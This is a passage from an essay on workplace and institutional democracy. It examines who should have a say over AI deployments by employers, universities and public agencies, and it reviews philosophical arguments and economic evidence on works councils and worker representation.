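A company could manipulate the subjection test by outsourcing more of its work so that it has fewer people to consult. Contracted call-centre agents who follow the company's scripts and shifts are subject to it in practice, but a strict reading of the test could exclude them because they have no employment contract. Christiano's *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) explores the idea that being able to make voluntary exchanges is itself a way of having a say. As Fung and Gray explain, he also sees that the side with more at stake usually has less bargaining power,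 because its alternatives are worse. Contractors whose work a bot can do have very little to bargain with.

Even worker ownership does not settle who counts as affected. In *Migration and demos in the democratic firm*, Cockburn and Preminger use a case study of a worker-owned firm to argue that workplace democracy raises new questions about workers who cross the firm's boundary.

None of these tests handles all four cases well, and Valentini thinks it is a mistake to look for one that does. She would decide who gets a say based on the purpose of each practice and what is feasible. A reasonable compromise is to vary the test with the strength of the right. Giving notice takes little effort, so an institution can give it to nearly everyone a system might affect. Vetoes make decisions slower and easier to block, so they should probably go only to people the institution commands or people whose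 health or livelihood depends heavily on the system.

### When affected groups disagree

Counting more people as affected brings more disagreement. Students may want free access to a chatbot that their professors oppose. A milder form of this conflict arose over the University of California's November 2026 agreement with OpenAI, when the student regent argued for equal access and the Academic Senate wanted a delay. Students and faculty both have a claim to a say under every version of the principle, so none of the tests settles such a dispute.

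Students would outvote the faculty at almost any university, but the faculty would have to redesign the courses. Anna Stilz, one of the critics Fung and Gray discuss, objects more generally that including a minority in a vote does little for it if it lacks the numbers to protect itself.

Fung suggests asking whose interest is more fundamental. In his example, a gay couple's interest in a lasting partnership outweighs a stranger's interest in not being offended by same-sex marriage. The chatbot dispute is harder because both sides have serious interests, the poor student in using the same tools as her classmates and the teacher in deciding how to teach. Fung leaves the principles for resolving such conflicts to later work.

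Dividing up the decision can reduce conflict. Goodin favours leaving each matter to the most local body that can handle it well. On a campus, students might have a strong say in whether the university pays for a tool, and instructors in whether their own courses allow it. Some conflict would remain, because instructors would still have to deal with the effects of students having free access.

Young proposed in 1990 that oppressed groups should be able to veto policies that directly affect them. For example, women could veto policies on reproductive rights. Students and professors aren't oppressed groups in her sense, and if each could veto the other's plans, whichever group preferred the existing arrangement would win. That arrangement also favors some students, because without a university contract, those who can afford a good subscription keep their advantage over those who can't.

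Conflicts that nobody notices may do more damage. A union of permanent staff might accept a customer-service bot because it threatens only the contractors. If only the union has a formal voice, the contractors may end up worse off than if neither group had one, because management can say it consulted the workforce.

### Who speaks for people who are not organised

Job applicants, future students, most patients and many contractors have no organisation to speak for them. Warren calls such a group a latent constituency, meaning people who share an important interest but have no representatives.

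Advocacy groups often volunteer to represent people who didn't elect them. Montanaro argues that such self-appointed representatives can represent people democratically, though they don't always. Fung makes the more modest claim that they give people some influence. He points out that groups campaigning for the poor would probably have other goals if the poor had other interests. This suggests a test for, say, a privacy group that opposes remote proctoring on students' behalf, which is whether it would change its position if it learned that most students preferred a webcam to a long trip to an exam hall.

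Advocates may also answer to the wrong people. Fung describes a 2011 study by Schmitz, Raggo and Bruno-van Vijfeijken, who interviewed leaders of international non-governmental organisations. The leaders thought they should be accountable to the people they served, among others, but said they were mainly accountable to donors and board members.

A well-intentioned programme can still harm people it doesn't serve, so they need to be consulted too. Fung and Gray describe how the Gates Foundation gave about $100 million for HIV and AIDS treatment and care in Botswana. Deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but infant mortality rose and maternal mortality rose sharply. Some critics argue that the programme's higher pay drew health workers away from primary care. If they are right, many of the people it harmed were mothers and babies who weren't its patients, and a consultation about AIDS treatment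 could easily have missed them. A hospital could likewise overlook a clinic's patients if it cut that clinic to pay for a triage tool and consulted only emergency patients about the tool.

Some unorganised people are easier to reach than they seem. An employer has the email addresses of last year's rejected applicants and could ask a sample of them about a proposed filter. They may not know why they were rejected, but they can say what they would want explained and which mistakes matter most to them.

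Institutions can also protect people without anyone representing them. Fung counts it as passive influence when laws, norms or economic conditions push an organisation to respect people's interests without those people doing anything. For example, a law against discrimination may lead an employer to check its filter even though no applicant has asked. This may be the most reliable help applicants can get, but it isn't a formal voice. Fung grants that influence is not the same as democratic control.

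Young wanted disadvantaged groups to have public resources to organise themselves, which would let them choose their own representatives. This could work for contractors who share a client, or for patients who share an illness. Rejected job applicants rarely know one another, and many lose interest once they find another job, so anyone who speaks for them will probably have to do so without being asked.

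## The argument that power over people should answer to them

Rejected job applicants have a claim to a say only because an AI system affects them. Employees and students have a further reason, which is that they must do what the institution tells them or risk losing a job or a degree. Some political philosophers conclude that a company or a university is enough like a state to need some of the same checks. Applied to AI, their argument has four premises:

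1. Employers, universities and public agencies exercise power over their members.
2. When they deploy AI, they extend that power or change how they use it.
3. Such power is legitimate only if the people subject to it share in controlling it.
4. Employers and universities do not now give those people a share in control.

If all four claims are true, institutions should give the people under their authority a share in control over AI deployment. Power is legitimate, in this sense, when whoever holds it has a right to use it, not just the ability. The argument does not depend on participation improving decisions, so it would hold even if managers chose better software on their own. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, count this as an advantage, because people who defend participation by its results have to abandon participation once another method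 gets better results.

### Dahl, Anderson and the idea of domination

Robert Dahl set out the best-known version of this argument in *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985). He reasoned that if people have a right to govern their state democratically, they have the same right in the company they work for, because both make decisions that bind their members. Philosophers call this the parallel case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economic Democracy*. Anyone who wants democracy in the state but not in the company has to name a difference between the two that justifies this, and much of the later debate has been about what that difference could be.

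Anderson (2015) compared employers to dictatorships in her Princeton lectures, *Liberty, Equality, and Private Government*. In the book that followed, *Private Government* (2017), she describes the ordinary American workplace by asking readers to imagine a government that assigns almost everyone a superior. Superiors can change their orders without notice. The people below them cannot vote them out and have "no right to be consulted about the orders they are given". She calls such government private because the people in charge treat its decisions as none of their subjects' business.

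In 2016 Hélène Landemore and Isabelle Ferreras examined and rejected the main objections to comparing firms with states. González-Ricoy (2021), in *Little Republics*, calls theirs the most complete study of the analogy but thinks they say too little about the kind of authority managers and officials have. From his own comparison, he concludes that there is a strong reason to hold companies to standards like those for legitimate states, though other considerations could outweigh it. These standards are civil liberties, predictable rules and accountability to the people governed.

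Many of these writers draw on republicanism, a school of philosophy unrelated to the US Republican Party, which defines freedom as the absence of domination. Someone dominates you if they can interfere in your life as they please, whether or not they ever do. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, give the example of a benevolent dictator, whose subjects live well but have no guarantee that this will continue. Likewise, an employer that records its staff's every keystroke dominates them if nothing stops it from using the recordings against them, even if it never has.

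Iris Marion Young defines domination more broadly: people are dominated when others can determine the conditions of their actions and they cannot do the same in return. Under this definition, an institution can dominate people through its procedures even if every manager is considerate. The definition fits software, which often constrains people without any manager deciding to constrain them in particular.

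### Whether employers and universities govern people

Some economists deny that employers have any authority. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz wrote in 1972 that telling an employee to type a letter is like telling a grocer to sell you tuna, since either side can end the relationship. González-Ricoy replies that a boss can dismiss an employee and stay in the company, but an employee can't get rid of her boss without giving up her job.

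He adds that employers leave gaps in employment contracts on purpose, so that they can give new orders when a machine breaks or a colleague is ill. The same gaps let them bring in new technology. A call-centre contract signed in 2019 probably doesn't mention software that scores an agent's tone of voice, so the employer can introduce it without asking unless a law or a union contract prevents this.

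Other critics accept that employers have authority but say it is too mild to need democratic checks. They argue that the state can send armed officers or put you in prison, while an employer can at worst dismiss you. González-Ricoy grants that force calls for stricter checks but doubts that force is what makes checks necessary. Citizens expect democratic control over many state decisions that involve no force, such as a public apology or the use of public land. Dismissal can also do serious harm, including poverty, depression and permanent damage to a career.

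Churches and families are a problem for this reply. They also have authority over people for years, often in matters as serious as any job, yet few philosophers want every congregation to elect its priest. If force isn't what separates power that should answer to the people under it from power that needn't, something else must be, and the length and depth of the authority don't obviously distinguish a company from a strict church.

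A university controls less of a student's day than an employer does of a worker's, but it decides who passes, who graduates and who has cheated. The argument applies most easily to public agencies, because an agency that can stop someone's benefits is part of the state.

### What AI adds to that power

AI most clearly extends an institution's power through monitoring. A supervisor can listen to a few calls a week, while software can score all of them. According to González-Ricoy, employers rely on promotions and the threat of dismissal because effort has always been hard to measure and to enforce in court. When measurement becomes easy, the threat of dismissal covers every minute of a shift, even though no written rule has changed.

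AI can also hide the rules behind a decision. A worker can dispute a foreman's rule once she knows it, but a model that ranks staff by patterns in past data may follow no rule that anyone could write down, and its supplier may keep its workings secret. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) calls this an "opacity deficit" and adds a "political community deficit", meaning roughly that the authority does not come from a process the community shares in. It proposes that citizens help write a constitution for AI. Such a constitution would mostly concern the companies that build models, but both deficits also arise when a university buys a grading tool.

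Finally, one setting can apply to everybody at once, so a badly chosen threshold can harm every claimant in the country, far more people than an unfair supervisor could. Wielinga and Buijsman mention a system that profiles job-seekers in Austria and several that look for benefit fraud in the Netherlands. They note that civil servants in Dutch municipalities have developed such systems within their own powers, so the elected government may never have made a policy choice about them.

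But AI can also make power less arbitrary. Rota software that follows a published rule will not give the best shifts to friends, as a supervisor might. Anderson complained partly that bosses can change their orders at any time. A fixed rule improves on that, but how much depends on whether the staff can read it and whether managers can change it overnight. Often the discretion has only moved from the supervisor to whoever configures the software, whom the staff may never meet.

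The premise that AI extends power is true of only some deployments. It is clearly true of algorithmic management, automated fraud checks and exam proctoring, but doubtful for an optional chatbot. The University of California's November 2026 agreement with OpenAI lets students use ChatGPT for free but gives the university little power over them. The Academic Senate objected mainly to how administrators had made the decision. An optional tool can later become compulsory in practice, for instance if managers begin to expect the output of someone who uses it, but this may never happen.

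### Consent and the freedom to leave

The oldest objection to shared control is that people agreed to the institution's authority when they joined and can leave if they no longer agree. The philosopher Richard Arneson calls voluntariness the most significant difference between firms and states. The economist Tyler Cowen, who gave a critical response to Anderson's lectures, has argued that flexible labour markets reduce the risk of abuse because workers can leave a bad boss. He introduced his response in Marginal Revolution's *My Tanner lecture comment on Elizabeth Anderson* (2015).

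How easily people can leave is partly a factual question. According to *Talking About Private Government*, Anderson thinks exit is a real option for only a small minority. That seems too pessimistic for the United States, where around three million people have quit a job in a typical recent month. González-Ricoy more carefully argues that quitting is usually easier than emigrating, but that people who quit still lose seniority and colleagues, and some have signed agreements not to work for a competitor. Quitting also helps only if other jobs are better. A warehouse worker who dislikes being tracked gains nothing by moving if every warehouse nearby uses similar software.

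González-Ricoy replies that even easy exit wouldn't settle the matter. People can leave a town much more easily than a country, yet hardly anyone thinks a mayor needs less democratic control for that reason. He argues that free entry and exit are enough to justify a boxing match, which is soon over, but not authority that lasts all day for years and affects people's basic interests. A critic could answer that a town can fine people and a company can't, which brings the dispute back to how much force matters. Even so, the town comparison shows that the ability to leave doesn't remove the case for a say, although it may weaken it.

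Consent also depends on what people knew when they gave it. Someone who takes a job after reading that software will monitor her calls has agreed to more than a colleague hired ten years earlier, who agreed only to her employer's reasonable requests. Employers who rely on consent therefore have a reason to disclose their AI systems in job advertisements and to treat existing staff differently from new recruits.

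The usual objection to giving students a say is that they stay only a few years. They will not live with the long-term results of a decision, and by the time they understand the institution they are about to graduate. This is a sensible reason to limit their control over a new campus or a pension scheme, but a much weaker one for AI, because the contracts are short. California State University renewed its contract with OpenAI for three years, which is most of the length of a degree. American students may also vote in the town where they study, even though many leave after four years. Rapid turnover does make it harder for student representatives to gain experience, which is a reason to give them staff support and overlapping terms.

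Benefit claimants never joined anything, and usually have no other agency to go to. Neither consent nor exit justifies an agency's power over them.

### Owners, trustees and experts

Another objection is that the right to decide already belongs to someone. A company's owners risk their money and appoint the managers, and a university's trustees are legally responsible for it. On this view, requiring them to share control with employees or students would take away a right that is theirs.

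But owning things doesn't automatically bring authority over people. The philosopher Christopher McMahon points out that lending friends your car doesn't give you the right to direct everything they do in it. On his view, a manager's authority comes from public law, so a legislature could attach conditions to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shareholders do not strictly own a large corporation, which is a legal entity in its own right. Ferreras, in *Democratizing the Corporation*, calls workers "labor investors" because they, like shareholders, have put something into the firm. The ownership objection is stronger for small family businesses, and some defenders of workplace democracy would exempt them.

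Trustees have a better argument than owners, based on the university's purpose rather than on property. That purpose includes serving students who have not been born. Current professors and students could easily agree on something that suits them and harms the institution later. This is a good reason for trustees to keep a final vote on long commitments, but they can still share earlier decisions, such as which uses of AI to rule out.

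A more practical objection is that affected people often lack expertise. Few nurses can evaluate a triage model, and few students can understand a data-processing agreement. González-Ricoy (2014), in *Firms, States, and Democracy*, uses this objection to illustrate the parallel between states and firms. Most voters couldn't run a finance ministry, but that doesn't disqualify them from voting. They elect representatives, who employ people with the necessary skills. Workers could likewise elect managers or hire advisers.

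Much of what an institution decides about AI isn't technical. The philosopher Annette Zimmermann, writing for Publix, a Berlin centre for journalism, argues that good collective decisions about AI also need people's views on values. For example, an engineer can estimate how many honest students each setting of a proctoring system would wrongly flag, but knows no better than the students whether two in a hundred is acceptable. But representatives who can't check the estimate have to trust it, and it often comes from the supplier. Giving them a formal say may therefore achieve little without a budget for independent advice.

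### Laws that elected legislatures already make

The premise that members lack a share in control is mostly true of American companies, where roughly nine in ten workers have no union. It is less true of universities, where faculty senates have authority over courses, though students and most staff have little. Some institutions do give members a share in control, such as Mondragon, a group of worker cooperatives in the Basque Country that employs more than 70,000 people. Critics say, however, that some of the subsidiaries it has bought do not follow cooperative principles.

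Critics can also argue that workers already have a say over their employers as citizens, since they can vote out the legislators who make employment, privacy and discrimination law. McMahon, as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Private Government*, sees government and management as parts of a single system of authority. He holds that the moral case for democracy applies without qualification only at the top of that system. If an elected parliament decides that companies work best under managers alone, employees have at most a weak complaint.

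González-Ricoy answers, first, that an all-powerful president for life would rule undemocratically even if the people had appointed the president in a fair vote. The second answer is that towns still need elections when the national parliament has them, because a mayor, like a chief executive, has discretion that the law doesn't cover and can abuse it.

Wielinga and Buijsman apply this to AI. Suppose a law requires AI systems to watermark everything they generate. The legislature has decided about watermarks, but it hasn't decided that companies may replace their translators with AI as long as the translations are watermarked. Laws leave many such choices to employers, and the translators have had no say in them.

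The objection is stronger when a legislature has considered the choice and deliberately left it to managers. In that case, the translators had their democratic argument and lost it. González-Ricoy would say this weakens their complaint but does not remove it. Wielinga and Buijsman would also ask whether the legislature gave proper weight to the interests of the people affected, though a losing side will nearly always believe it did not.

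### Himmelreich's case against democratizing AI

Supporters of participation write in Tech Policy Press' *The Participatory Turn* that loud arguments against democratizing AI are rare. The best-known is *Against “Democratizing AI”* by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022), which opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from its design to its deployment. Himmelreich does not object to democracy itself, and thinks reformers should improve the democratic quality of existing administrations and executives.

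His main objection is that the demand has weak grounds. Participation takes money and time and can lead to worse-informed decisions, so it needs a justification. According to Maas and Moreno Inglés, he thinks a need for democratic legitimation could provide one where power is coercive, has pervasive effects on people's lives, or involves them in a shared system of cooperation. He finds that AI by itself meets none of these conditions. A court that uses a risk score is coercive, but it was already coercive before it used one. The pervasive effects likewise come from the institutions and social structures around an AI system.

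He has four further objections. New forms of participation duplicate the work of existing bodies. They use resources in a way that leads to injustice, because the most disadvantaged people have the least time, money and freedom to organise. They are also morally short-sighted, so they create new oversights and moral problems. Finally, they are the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompted them, because a majority can vote for a discriminatory hiring filter.

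Maas and Moreno Inglés answer that AI does coerce people, in the sense that nobody in a modern society can avoid it. They acknowledge that this isn't what coercion usually means, and the wider sense would justify too much. People can't avoid electricity either, but few think this gives them a right to help choose their employer's wiring. Their better reply is that designers build choices into a system, such as what counts as fair, and those choices affect particular groups. It is therefore a mistake to attribute all the effects to society and none to the technology.

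Wielinga and Buijsman argue that some systems pass Himmelreich's own test. Social media networks pass because they have pervasive effects and could not exist without their algorithms. Systems that detect benefit fraud pass because they belong to agencies that can coerce people. To address unequal resources, Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and asking them to help more with governing systems than with designing them, since design takes more work. They admit that it is unfair to ask people to participate if their participation can't be effective. They also expect a process that properly represents oppressed groups to reduce discrimination, but concede that there may be better ways to reduce it.

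Neither reply deals with the charge of moral short-sightedness. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) describes eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, but grants that democratizing AI may have real drawbacks.

Himmelreich's main objection is weaker against giving people a say inside institutions than against the wider movement he criticises. If the coercion comes from the employer rather than its software, the employer needs to be accountable, and Dahl and Anderson would agree. Participation also isn't redundant in a workplace that has no union or elected committee. He is more persuasive about institutions that already have such bodies. A university with a faculty senate probably doesn't need a separate AI assembly, and would do better to give the senate earlier access to contracts and add students and staff to the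 committees that read them.

His objection also shows that the argument from power isn't specific to AI, which supporters of AI councils tend to overlook. If the argument entitles nurses to share control of rota software, it also entitles them to share control of the rota, and perhaps of decisions about which wards close. Anyone who wants a right that applies only to AI has to base it on what AI adds, and should limit it to systems that extend the institution's power.

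### How much formal voice follows

Even if all four premises are true, "a share in control" could mean several things. Notice isn't enough, because it gives people no control. Consultation has a similar weakness. Maas and Moreno Inglés argue that developers who may ignore what participants say, or stop inviting them, have as much arbitrary power as before. The same is true of a manager who only has to consult the staff.

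An experiment by Lee and colleagues in 2019, which Wielinga and Buijsman describe, gives this argument some support. Participants used an algorithm that divided goods among a group. Explaining how it worked did not make them think it fairer, but letting them discuss and change the result did, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. But the participants may just have discovered that the division was already good. People can also feel fairly treated by a process that gives them no power, and Arnstein accused city officials of arranging this.

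A small addition can make consultation much stronger. Maas and Moreno Inglés want the law to require an independent person in each AI design process, who would suggest participants and check how developers used their input. Developers would have to publish how they used it, and participants could contest the result. An employer or a university could follow the same procedure before deploying a system. If the independent person could also send a decision back, this would check management's power without giving anyone else a veto.

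Whether that is enough depends on why domination is wrong. Some republicans want workers to have only as much voice as they need to prevent arbitrary treatment, a position the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls workplace republicanism. Reviewable consultation, clear rules and protection against unfair dismissal could satisfy them. Young's ideal of self-determination requires a more active role for workers, such as bargaining or co-determination.

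A right to block a particular system is harder to derive from this argument. Dahl's parallel with the state most naturally supports electing the people in charge, just as citizens elect a city council but don't vote on its software. In German steel and mining companies, workers and shareholders have equal votes on the supervisory board, and a neutral arbiter resolves conflicts. This gives workers a nearly equal share of control without a separate right over technology. Ferreras would give workers and shareholders a chamber each and require both chambers to agree on important matters, so each side would in effect have a veto. *Workplace Democracy, the Bicameral Firm, and Stakeholder Theory* warns that such a firm risks gridlock.

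An absolute veto also creates a new unaccountable power. If hospital staff could permanently block a triage tool, they would have power over patients who can't vote them out. Co-determination avoids much of this problem if a neutral body can settle disagreements, since neither side then makes the final decision.

The four premises support giving affected people only a share of control, not full community control. *The Right to AI* (2025) defends the much stronger claim that every affected person and community is entitled to "shape, critique, and govern" AI infrastructures. But it treats AI as a collective resource, a view someone could reject while accepting everything Anderson says about bosses.

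The argument also has limits. Jacob and Neuhäuser (2018), in *Workplace Democracy, Market Competition and Republican Self-Respect*, conclude that principled arguments don't show that every workplace must be democratic. They think workers who want a democratic workplace must have a fair chance of finding one, so governments should currently promote such workplaces. González-Ricoy wants stronger checks on all employers, but he would leave managers free to redeploy staff when someone is ill or when demand changes. He also doubts that philosophers can choose the right institutions without help from social scientists.

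For systems that monitor, evaluate or discipline people, the argument supports a right that management can't override alone. That right could take the form of collective bargaining, co-determination with a neutral body, or consultation with an independent reviewer who can send the decision back. For an optional chatbot, the argument supports notice and perhaps consultation. It gives job applicants little support, because an employer that rejects them has no continuing authority over them.

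## The argument that participation leads to better decisions

Many supporters of participation argue that institutions would make fewer mistakes if they first asked the people affected by a decision. Even a university buying an optional chatbot can choose the wrong product or pay for one nobody needs. The argument also applies to job applicants, who may know how a hiring filter goes wrong. Unlike the argument from power, it depends on whether participation leads to better results.

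### What people know and when they share it

Managers choosing an AI system usually know its price and what the supplier promises, but the people who do the work know how the job differs from its written description. A clinic's receptionist may know, for example, that many patients who miss appointments depend on a bus that runs late. Scheduling software trained on attendance records would classify these patients as unreliable and double-book their slots, and neither the manager nor the supplier would understand why the waiting room was full.

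Asking people is only worthwhile if they know something the decision-maker doesn't and that knowledge could change the decision. Both conditions come from *An Economic Analysis of Works Councils* (Freeman and Lazear, 1995), which uses simple economic models to work out when elected employee committees help a company. By that reasoning, staff have much more to add about a shift-scheduling program than about a spam filter.

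People also have reasons to keep quiet. Factory workers who find a faster way to do a job may hide it, because their employer could then cut the rate per piece. An experienced call-centre agent is in a similar position if her employer, planning to train a bot, asks how she calms angry customers.

Freeman and Lazear illustrate the problem with an employer who asks staff how much pay they would give up for a benefit. Staff who value the benefit highly understate how much they want it, because the employer would otherwise cut their wages more in exchange. The employer therefore learns nothing from the answers, and both sides miss a deal that would have suited them better. Freeman and Lazear conclude that workers will tell the truth only if they have some control over how the employer uses their information. This is a reason to give workers a formal voice in decisions, not just ask for their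 suggestions.

Employers also have information that workers need, but workers often doubt it. Suppose workers rate a normal pace of work at 10, a fast pace at 6 and losing their jobs at 2. In bad years the firm closes unless everyone works fast, but in good years it can afford the normal pace. Managers gain from claiming that every year is bad, so workers who can't see the accounts ignore the claim and choose one pace for all years. If they think more than half of years are good, they insist on the normal pace, and the firm closes in the first bad year. A council with a right to see the accounts could prevent this. In interviews Freeman and Joel Rogers conducted in the early 1990s, one manager said that councils were "more credible than management" when there was bad news. An employer that says it must automate or close needs the same kind of credibility.

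Someone also has to tell the decision-makers what people know. Freeman and Lazear calculate how often a randomly chosen committee would get the majority's view wrong. If 70% of staff prefer one of two options, a single representative gets it wrong 30% of the time, a committee of three 22% and a committee of five 16%. Larger committees help little when staff are almost evenly split. Elected committees may also misrepresent staff, because people who hold minority views or dislike their jobs are more likely to stand for election.

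### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Frontline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which reports to investigate. Since 2016 they have seen a risk score that software calculates from county records. Cheng and colleagues analysed four years of these decisions and interviewed the workers for *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). They found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in the share of reports investigated, and that the workers' judgement cut this to 9%.

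The workers did this by looking at a family's whole situation and adjusting for what the score missed. For instance, the score doesn't account for what the caller alleges, so a family with a long record of contact with public services can score highly even when the complaint is trivial. In an earlier study, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) examined what happened when a technical fault made the same tool display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

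The 20% figure comes from a simulation, because the county never let the algorithm decide alone. A smaller racial gap also doesn't prove that workers chose the right families to investigate, and the study's results on predictive accuracy were more mixed.

These findings support the value of frontline knowledge more directly than that of formal voice. The staff used their discretion on one case at a time, after the county had adopted the tool. A county could get the same benefit by letting staff override the score, without consulting them about whether to buy the tool or how to configure it. Staff would plausibly have pointed out the missing allegations if asked early enough, but the study didn't test this, and it didn't examine what the families could have contributed.

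An institution that collects people's knowledge may still not act on it. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) examined 22 documents from three American public-sector deployments, including Allegheny's. They argue that agencies record the comments that fit their forms and filter out others, such as demands not to deploy a system at all. An agency can then hold many meetings and deploy much the same system it would have deployed without them. Pandey and Saxena chose their cases to show different versions of this problem, so the study can't establish how common it is. If they are right, some disappointing results of participation came from agencies that didn't listen, and are weak evidence about what happens when an agency does.

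### Fair procedures and cooperation

People also tend to cooperate more with a decision when they think the process was fair. This matters for AI because reluctant staff can easily make a tool useless, for example by dismissing its alerts unread.

In a 1990 experiment, the psychologists Lind, Kanfer and Earley gave students a task and set them a target. Some students could give their views before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke too late to change the target thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

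So people may value a hearing that can't change anything. This weakens the argument that participation rights should be binding because participation makes people more cooperative, since a manager could get the same cooperation from a consultation she intends to ignore. I expect staff would notice eventually, but an afternoon-long experiment can't show how long that takes.

Workplace experiments give mixed support. In 1948, Coch and French reported on a pyjama factory in Virginia that was changing how its employees worked. In the group that managers simply told about the change, output stayed low and 17% of the workers quit within 40 days. Groups that helped plan the change recovered quickly and then produced more than before. But each group was small, and when French and two colleagues ran a similar experiment in a Norwegian shoe factory in 1960, participation made no difference to output.

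More recent field experiments tested anonymous staff surveys in Indian garment factories and Chinese manufacturing. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) reports that the surveys raised job satisfaction and reduced quitting. The surveys gave workers no formal power, so these results also suggest that being heard has value even without a right to block decisions.

### Why employers offer too little voice

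One objection is that if participation improves decisions, profit-seeking employers should offer it without a law. Freeman and Lazear answer with a model in which giving workers more power at first raises the joint surplus, the total that the firm and its workers gain from their relationship, because decisions improve. Past some point the surplus falls because management loses too much control. The workers' share of the surplus grows throughout because power helps them bargain.

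An invented example shows what follows.

| Workers' power | Joint surplus | Workers' share | Workers receive | Firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |
| Level 2 | 120 | 30% | 36 | 84 |
| Level 3 | 130 | 40% | 52 | 78 |
| Level 4 | 125 | 50% | 62.5 | 62.5 |

The firm stops at level 2, where it keeps 84, although the joint surplus is largest at level 3. The workers would go on to level 4, where they receive the most but the joint surplus is smaller. In the general version, R is the joint surplus, τ is the workers' share, and both depend on the workers' power, x. The firm maximises what it keeps, (1 − τ)R, by stopping where R′ = τ′R / (1 − τ). The right-hand side is positive, so the joint surplus is still rising at that point.

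Councils also cost something to run. Suppose level 1 means no council and any council uses up 6 of the surplus. At level 2 the firm would then keep 70% of 114, or 79.8, slightly less than the 80 it keeps with no council. So it would not set up a council, even though level 3 would still produce 124 in total.

A bargain between the firm and its workers might solve this problem without a law. Moving from level 2 to level 3 costs the firm 6 and benefits the workers by 16, so the workers could offer, say, a pay cut worth 10 in return for more power. Freeman and Lazear rule out such side payments by assumption. In practice, workers without a union have nobody to make the offer for them, and they would have to trust the employer not to take the power back later.

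The conflict also disappears if something outside the firm fixes the workers' share. At a constant 30%, the firm would keep 70, 84, 91 and 87.5 at the four levels, so both sides would prefer level 3. Freeman and Lazear think this is partly why councils exist mostly in countries where unions and employers negotiate much of workers' pay for whole industries. A German-style council may therefore not work the same way in the United States, where companies mostly set their own pay.

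American history fits the model fairly well. In the 1920s many companies set up councils voluntarily, and at their peak these covered about 10% of the workforce in manufacturing, mining, transport and utilities. Most companies abandoned them in the following decade. Workers complained that the councils had no real power, and when business worsened, many firms cut pay and jobs without consulting the councils.

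The model supports a legal right to some power, but a legislator can't use it to decide how much. A law that gave workers all the power they wanted would give them more than the amount that maximizes the surplus, and nobody knows how the surplus varies with workers' power in a particular workplace. Finding out whether real rights raise the surplus requires data.

### Worker representatives in Germany and Finland

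Employers that give workers a voice also differ in other ways from those that don't, so comparing the two can mislead. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which a law happens to divide similar firms into groups. Two good ones concern workers' representatives on company boards and management bodies.

Until August 1994, nearly all German stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints the executives and often approves large investments. A reform then removed this requirement for new corporations with up to 500 employees but kept it for existing ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) compared corporations founded in the two years before the reform with those founded in the two years after.

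Worker directors made no detectable difference to wages. After adjustment for the kinds of people each firm employed, pay was 0.4% to 2.3% higher at firms with worker directors, and the main comparisons rule out an effect above about 4%. Output per worker was 2% to 8% higher, but the standard error was 11 or 12 percentage points, so the true effect could easily be negative. These firms also had perhaps 50% more capital per worker, although this estimate is imprecise too.

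The Finnish study by Harju and colleagues found clearer benefits. From 1991, workers in Finnish firms with at least 150 employees had a right to representation in management. The researchers compared firms that had 150 to 250 employees in 1988 with firms that had 50 to 149, and followed both groups until 1997. Across about 6,200 yearly observations of firms, output per worker rose by about 7% more in the larger firms, with a plausible range of roughly 1% to 14%. About two percentage points fewer of their workers left each year for unemployment or other non-employment, from a starting rate of around 16%. Profit margins and the rate at which workers moved to other jobs didn't change.

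The evidence for the rise in productivity is weaker than the evidence for the fall in job losses. The study tested many outcomes, which makes some false positives likely. After a correction for this, the fall in job losses remained clearly significant, but the rise in output per worker did not. Finland was also in a deep recession, when avoiding layoffs matters most. Larger firms may have fared differently in the recession for other reasons, but the researchers checked for this in several ways and got similar results.

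They also studied a 2008 reform that extended staff representatives to firms with 20 to 29 employees. Output per worker changed by about 0.3%, with a standard error of 1.2 points, which is a fairly precise estimate of almost no effect. The reform mostly gave workers rights to information and consultation, so the result is evidence against large productivity gains from consultation alone in small firms.

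Neither Germany's nor Finland's arrangement lets workers hold up a decision. In Germany the shareholders' directors could outvote the workers', and in Finland the worker representatives on management teams could almost never vote. The German system, which economists call codetermination, is closer to consultation on the usual scale of influence. Harju and colleagues surveyed 111 Finnish representatives and found that fewer than 5% thought they could affect strategic decisions about production, outsourcing or investment.

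Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, describe an analysis of ten major reforms across 14 European democracies that found no significant effect on productivity or wage growth. They suggest that effects are small partly because the laws give workers little authority and many European employers already involve their staff informally. If so, the same laws might have a larger effect in American companies that don't consult their staff. They might also have a smaller effect, because American managers and workers are less used to cooperating. The European data can't show which is more likely.

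### Robots, AI and works councils

Works councils have stronger rights than these representatives, including a right to withhold agreement to some kinds of workplace monitoring. The evidence on them relates more closely to AI but is weaker on cause and effect, because no law has divided otherwise similar firms into those with councils and those without.

Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, used a yearly survey of around 15,000 German workplaces, linked to employment records, to identify plants that first installed robots between 2015 and 2018. They compared what happened to production workers there with what happened to similar workers elsewhere, separately for plants with and without works councils. The arrival of robots made workers about four percentage points more likely to keep their jobs at plants with a council, but there was no such gain at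 plants without one.

Plants with councils also bought better robots, and their productivity grew faster afterwards. They already trained a larger share of their workers than plants without councils, and the gap grew from about 5 percentage points to about 15 around the time the robots arrived. Findeisen and colleagues suggest that a council makes an employer take account of the harm to displaced workers, so the employer buys a robot only if it is considerably better than the people it replaces.

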